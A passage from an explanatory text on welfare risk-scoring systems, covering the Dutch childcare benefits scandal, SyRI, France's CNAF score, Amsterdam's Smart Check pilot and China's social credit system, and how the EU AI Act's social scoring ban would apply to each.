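Suppose officials override 50 of 1,000 software recommendations. The agency rechecks all 50 and finds that 40 were right to override. It also rechecks a random sample of 95 of the 950 accepted recommendations and finds 19 mistakes. That suggests about 190 mistakes among all the accepted recommendations, and about 230 software errors in total. Officials were right in 80% of their overrides but caught only about 17% of the errors. Because the sample is small, the true share caught could be anywhere from about an eighth to a quarter, but even at a quarter, officials would have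 missed most errors. If the agency had rechecked only the overrides, it would have found the 80% figure but not the errors officials missed.

Rechecking works best where documents such as payslips can later show whether a decision was correct. For a decision about exceptional hardship, it would mainly measure how consistent officials are.

Language models make it harder to count how often officials reject a system's output. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare, includes chatbots built on language models among the systems caseworkers now have to adapt to. If a chatbot drafts a letter refusing Nadia's claim, Eva may have no "reject" button to press. She can correct one sentence, rewrite the letter or send it as it is. To learn whether she catches the chatbot's mistakes, the agency would have to save the draft and the letter she sent, and have someone compare them with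 the payslips.

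## Where fraud detection ends and social scoring begins

Benefit agencies pay far more people than they can check, so they must choose which claims to examine. Governments argue that a score is the best way to choose. Random checks fall mostly on honest people, who then have to find payslips and bank statements. Officials can also pick files by experience, but their hunches may be no fairer than a score. Even the poor model in Nadia's agency led investigators to far more cheats than random checks would have.

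Early checks can also protect claimants from debt. A family overpaid by €300 a month owes €600 if the agency notices after two months and €3,600 if it notices after a year. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to the Dutch parliament about a risk model for childcare and rent benefits, gives this protection as one of the model's purposes.

*Principes voor profilering* (2026), by the Dutch Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme (state commission against discrimination and racism), concludes that agencies often cannot show that profiling works better than random checks. An agency could test this by choosing some files at random and comparing the results with those of score-based checks. If 1,000 score-based checks find 120 wrong payments and 1,000 random checks find 100, the score has added only 20, which may be too few to justify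 using it.

The commission also objects that profiling leads agencies to check the same groups repeatedly. Suppose an agency checks 5,000 of its 100,000 claimants each year. If it chooses them at random, about 23% of the people who claim for five years will face at least one check, but the chance of facing one every year is about one in three million. If it uses a score based on facts that rarely change, such as a low income, it could check the same 5,000 people every year.

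The commission wants the government to stop its current profiling and check either a random selection of claims or all of them. In June, Beckerman (2026) asked the government in parliament to carry out this advice (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*). Checking everyone treats people equally, but the check still has to be sound. Robodebt, for example, applied the same faulty calculation to hundreds of thousands of people.

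### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96% for families on low incomes. The tax authority's benefits division pays in advance and settles the exact amount later, so it can easily pay too much. Around 2013 the public learned that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Politicians were already pressing the division to fight fraud, and in April 2013 it began using a risk model.

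Each month, the model scored pending claims between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.05. Officials examined as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had staff for. The model used data such as income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and nursery. The division had trained it on claims that staff had found correct or incorrect, and later added more examples, including claims that the model had selected and some that staff had picked at random.

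One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch, and a "no" raised the score. According to the ministry, staff had found more mistakes in claims from people without Dutch nationality, some of whom struggled with the application. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory in July 2020. Its *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* points out that the model had no indicator for lawful residence, although a foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on it. A Swedish parent entitled to the benefit therefore counted as a greater risk than a Dutch parent in the same position.

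The model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, so contrary to some accounts, it did not penalise people for having a second nationality. But the division had kept unneeded records of second nationalities, and officials also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

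The division dropped the nationality indicator for childcare benefits in October 2018, when it no longer helped predict mistakes. In an analysis of the 1,000 highest scores, people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes under €20,000 were overrepresented. The Dutch Ministry of Finance attributes this partly to the larger benefits that poorer families receive, but does not rule out bias.

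An official reviewed every claim that the division finally selected, checking it against the legal requirements without seeing the score or the reason for the selection. Hiding the score did little for parents here, although hiding it at first can help a reviewer think independently. The reviewers presumably knew that their files had been selected as doubtful, but not why, so they could only search for any fault.

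The authority could demand the entire benefit back if a parent had not signed the childcare contract or had not paid her full share of the cost. Suppose a year's childcare costs €12,000, of which the state pays €10,800 and the parent owes €1,200. If she pays €200 too little, she has to repay the full €10,800. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so before then even a conscientious reviewer who applied it would have demanded a repayment that ruined the family.

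Reviewers could also label a parent a fraudster, however minor the error. If she then owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let her pay in instalments. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection. Amnesty International considers this an incentive to take as much as possible. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. Some families lost their homes, and some parents lost their jobs or marriages.

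Accounts differ on what happened immediately after the model selected someone. Amnesty International writes that the authority suspended the benefit. The ministry says that people already receiving the benefit kept it and waited only for any increase they had requested, while new applicants could wait several months for their first payment.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned a month later. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The government promised at least €30,000 to each person it had wrongly accused. The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the nationality data, according to Computable, a Dutch IT news site. The division had already stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for objections and complaints, and had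 abandoned it in July 2020 because the model did not meet GDPR requirements.

Amnesty International acknowledges that the model was only one cause of the scandal. Many parents came under suspicion because officials were investigating the agency that arranged their childcare, and the harsh repayment rule applied no matter how officials had found the error. The tax authority kept a separate register of fraud signals, known as FSV, that named about 270,000 people. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the data protection authority found FSV had no legal basis and no clearly defined purpose.

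### SyRI and the linking of records

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) used far more of the state's records. Under a 2014 law, Dutch municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and the labour inspectorate could combine their data in joint projects to look for fraud. The law listed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance.

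A government data bureau replaced names with codes and compared the combined records with a risk model. Someone who claimed benefits as a single person but shared an address with another adult might produce a match. The bureau restored the names behind the matches and sent them to the social affairs ministry, where analysts examined the matches again. The analysts reported the remaining people to the agencies, which decided whether to investigate. A report could stay in a register for two years.

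So people examined each match more than once before anyone could lose a benefit. When civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued, the government relied on these checks to argue that a report only started an inquiry and decided nothing. The district court in The Hague disagreed in February 2020, holding that a report already had a significant effect on someone's private life. It left open whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied, because it had found a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights.

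The judges accepted that the state has good reasons to fight fraud and may use new technology to do it, but they objected to the secrecy. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them, so the judges could not check its statement that the software did not learn by itself. The state also had no duty to tell people that it had reported them, and someone who found out could not trace how their data had led to the report.

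SyRI had run only in poorer districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would link residents to fraud because of low income or a migrant background. They declared the law incompatible with the right to private life because it did not strike a fair balance between that right and fighting fraud. The government did not appeal.

The analysts could not have made up for the secrecy. An analyst may notice that two records belong to different people with the same name, but she cannot give someone a chance to correct a record if he does not know the state is using it.

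### France's score for families

French authorities had scored families before, with GAMIN, a system the health ministry designed in 1970. It used infants' health certificates and facts such as the parents' occupation to find children who might need medical or social help. A high-risk result could lead to compulsory referral to special education. According to Genicot, children from the poorest families were more likely to be labelled high-risk, and the resulting criticism played a decisive part in France's 1978 restriction on automated decisions.

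Around 2010, France's family benefits agency, CNAF, introduced a score that estimates each month how likely a household is to have been overpaid. CNAF uses the highest scores to choose people for its most thorough checks, in which an inspector can look at bank records and visit the home.

The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of older versions and published it in 2023. A household scored higher if it had a low income, had no stable work, lived on the minimum-income benefit or spent much of its income on rent. Working while receiving a disability benefit also raised the score. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* describes Danish and French benefit algorithms that assigned higher risk based on nationality or low income. In France, the dispute has centred on poverty and disability.

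CNAF answers that it looks for overpayments, most of them honest mistakes, and that an inspector makes the decision in each case. Its argument has some force, because some benefits are much harder to claim correctly than others. A family with only a fixed child allowance rarely has anything to report, while a worker on irregular hours may have to declare her income four times a year. If she has a 3% chance of making a mistake each time, her chance of making at least one in a year is about 11%. A model designed to find mistakes will flag her, even if she is as honest as anyone else.

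Critics can reply that the state is then inspecting her because it gave her a harder form. The state could reduce such mistakes by simplifying the rules or filling in her declaration from payroll data, without searching anyone's bank account.

In October 2024, 15 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International's French section, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. They argue that it breaches data protection law and discriminates against people in poverty. The case was still pending in 2025.

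The inspector's role matters more here than the reviewer's did in the Dutch scandal, because she can find that a family owes nothing and close the file. But she cannot undo the inspection, or correct the imbalance if poor families face far more checks than others.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

An agency cannot prevent discrimination just by leaving nationality out of its model. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, looked for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. It chose whom to check by type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, students with a migration background were still more likely to be checked, and DUO apologised in 2024.

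Amsterdam knew about this danger when it developed Smart Check, a model meant to find welfare applications that deserved investigation before the city paid anyone. The model used 15 facts, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out nationality, gender and age. The developers chose a method that let them inspect how the model reached its results, and they hired outside reviewers. They also consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

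When the developers tested the model on different groups of applicants, they found that the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. To correct this, they reweighted the training data so that mistakes by applicants with a non-Western background counted for less and mistakes by others counted for more. This largely removed the difference on the old cases.

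In 2023 the city tried the model on new applications for three months. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The city had hoped for fewer investigations, but the model flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones that needed investigating. The alderman responsible ended the project that November.

The pilot was valuable because the city compared the model with its own caseworkers. If it had measured only whether the model found some incorrect applications, it might have called the project a success. Investigators still examined the flagged files, but this would not have removed the bias in who was flagged. Afterwards, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who may have biases that are harder to measure.

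### China's social credit system

Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner responsible for the AI Act, said that China used social scoring "to control individuals". The Chinese government announced a plan for a national social credit system in 2014. The name covers a collection of blacklists, company records, local experiments and efforts to share data between agencies. Many people imagine that a single number follows every Chinese citizen through life, but the government has never introduced one.

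China's Supreme People's Court runs the blacklist that affects individuals most. Since 2013 the court has listed people and companies that fail to carry out a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt. About 8.5 million people were on the list in late 2023. They cannot buy plane tickets or seats on the fastest trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. Airlines, railways and other bodies enforce the restrictions by checking the court's data.

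Creditors who won in court often could not collect because debtors hid their money, and the government presents the list as a remedy. It says the restrictions apply to people who could pay but refuse to, and end when they comply. A court decides whom to list, and a listed person can ask it to correct a mistake and then ask a higher court to reconsider.

Critics object that debt has nothing to do with train travel, and that a child should not lose a school place because of a parent's unpaid debt. They also criticise the public shaming of debtors and the use of the list against people who have offended the powerful. In 2017 the journalist Liu Hu could not book a flight because a court had listed him after he lost a defamation case. A judge's involvement can help to establish that a debt exists, but it does not make the travel ban a fitting penalty.

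Much of the system concerns businesses. Authorities file each company's licences, fines and other records under its 18-digit code. Tax offices grade companies, and regulators inspect those with poor records more often. A restaurant with repeated hygiene violations might see an inspector every month, which is close to ordinary regulation in many countries.

Some Chinese cities came closer to the popular image of social credit. Rongcheng started residents with 1,000 points. In Changsha's plan, people could gain points by giving blood, donating to the Chinese Red Cross or volunteering with the Communist Youth League, and lose them for traffic violations or for not paying their employees. Genicot compares this to points-based driving licences, but notes that a driver loses points only for breaking the law, whereas the Chinese schemes also reward conduct that the law merely considers virtuous.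 Many local schemes offered small rewards, such as discounts, and in 2019 a senior official said that cities could use personal scores for rewards but not for punishment.

Beijing has since tried to bring the system under common rules. Guidance from 2020 required authorities to have a legal basis for recording someone as untrustworthy or imposing a penalty. In March 2025 the Communist Party and the government issued 23 measures to unify the system across public bodies, companies and individuals. A plan issued in June graded records as minor, ordinary or serious and made them easier to clear. The central bank, which runs a separate register of loans, then said that from January 2026 it would stop showing overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan from 2020 to 2025 if borrowers repaid them by the end of March.

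These changes give people better ways to clear their names but keep the blacklists and the penalties in unrelated areas of life. The government published a draft general social credit law in 2022, but the main reforms of 2025 came as policy documents. Critics doubt that people can enforce such documents against a local authority.

### Which systems the EU ban would cover

| System | Data from a related setting? | Gathered over time? | Consequence proportionate? | Can the person learn of it and contest it? |
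|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare model | Mostly, but not nationality | Yes | No | Could contest the debt, but not the hidden score |
| SyRI | Only partly | Yes | Doubtful, given the secrecy | Hardly |
| French family score | Mostly | Yes | Disputed | Can contest the result of a check, but not easily the score |
| Amsterdam's pilot | Mostly | Yes | Probably | Partly, since the city discussed the model openly |
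| Chinese court blacklist | Yes for the debt, no for the penalties | Usually one judgment | Disputed | Yes, through the courts |
| Changsha's points | No | Yes | Depends on the penalty | Unclear |

The ban came too late to apply to the Dutch systems, but a new model like the one used for childcare benefits would probably violate it. The European Commission's guidelines describe a tax authority that scores recipients of child benefit by factors such as low income and dual nationality, stops their payments and denies them normal repayment terms. The guidelines treat this as banned on both grounds, unrelated data and disproportionate treatment.

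The example differs from the real Dutch case, in which the model did not use dual nationality and the authority refused instalments because of a fixed €3,000 threshold, not a score. The authority could argue that the model only selected files and that a separate rule produced the ruinous debts. That defence would probably fail, because the Commission counts an extra inspection as unfavourable treatment, and the authority could hardly justify inspecting people for their nationality.

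SyRI is a harder case. It searched for benefit fraud using records on education and debts, which suggests that the data came from settings unrelated to benefits. But the government said the software did not learn by itself, and if it only applied rules that people had written, the AI Act would not cover it. The government could also have defended SyRI by citing the statute that listed the permitted data, but a statute that violates human rights should not make a score lawful.

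Lawyers are most likely to disagree about the French score. CNAF can argue that its data are relevant, since income, rent and family circumstances help determine the benefits it pays. Its critics can answer, as Genicot does, that the ban covers even a single-purpose score if the treatment it leads to is unjustified. A finding by the Conseil d'État that the score discriminates against poor families would strengthen that argument. Lawyers can also dispute whether CNAF's older models count as AI, since they used a simple, long-established statistical method.

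Amsterdam's model would probably have been lawful under Article 5. It used facts relevant to a welfare application and led to an investigation, not to an automatic refusal. The city could still have broken discrimination law if it had kept using the model after the pilot.

The Chinese court blacklist punishes people in settings unrelated to their debts, the kind of treatment the EU wanted to prevent. Yet a court can put someone on the list without any AI, so an identical list in Europe might fall outside the ban and face challenges under human rights law instead. A points scheme like Changsha's would probably fall outside the ban too if clerks added up the points from a fixed table. The ban would almost certainly apply if software learned from residents' behaviour to rate them and the city then cut their benefits for volunteering too little.
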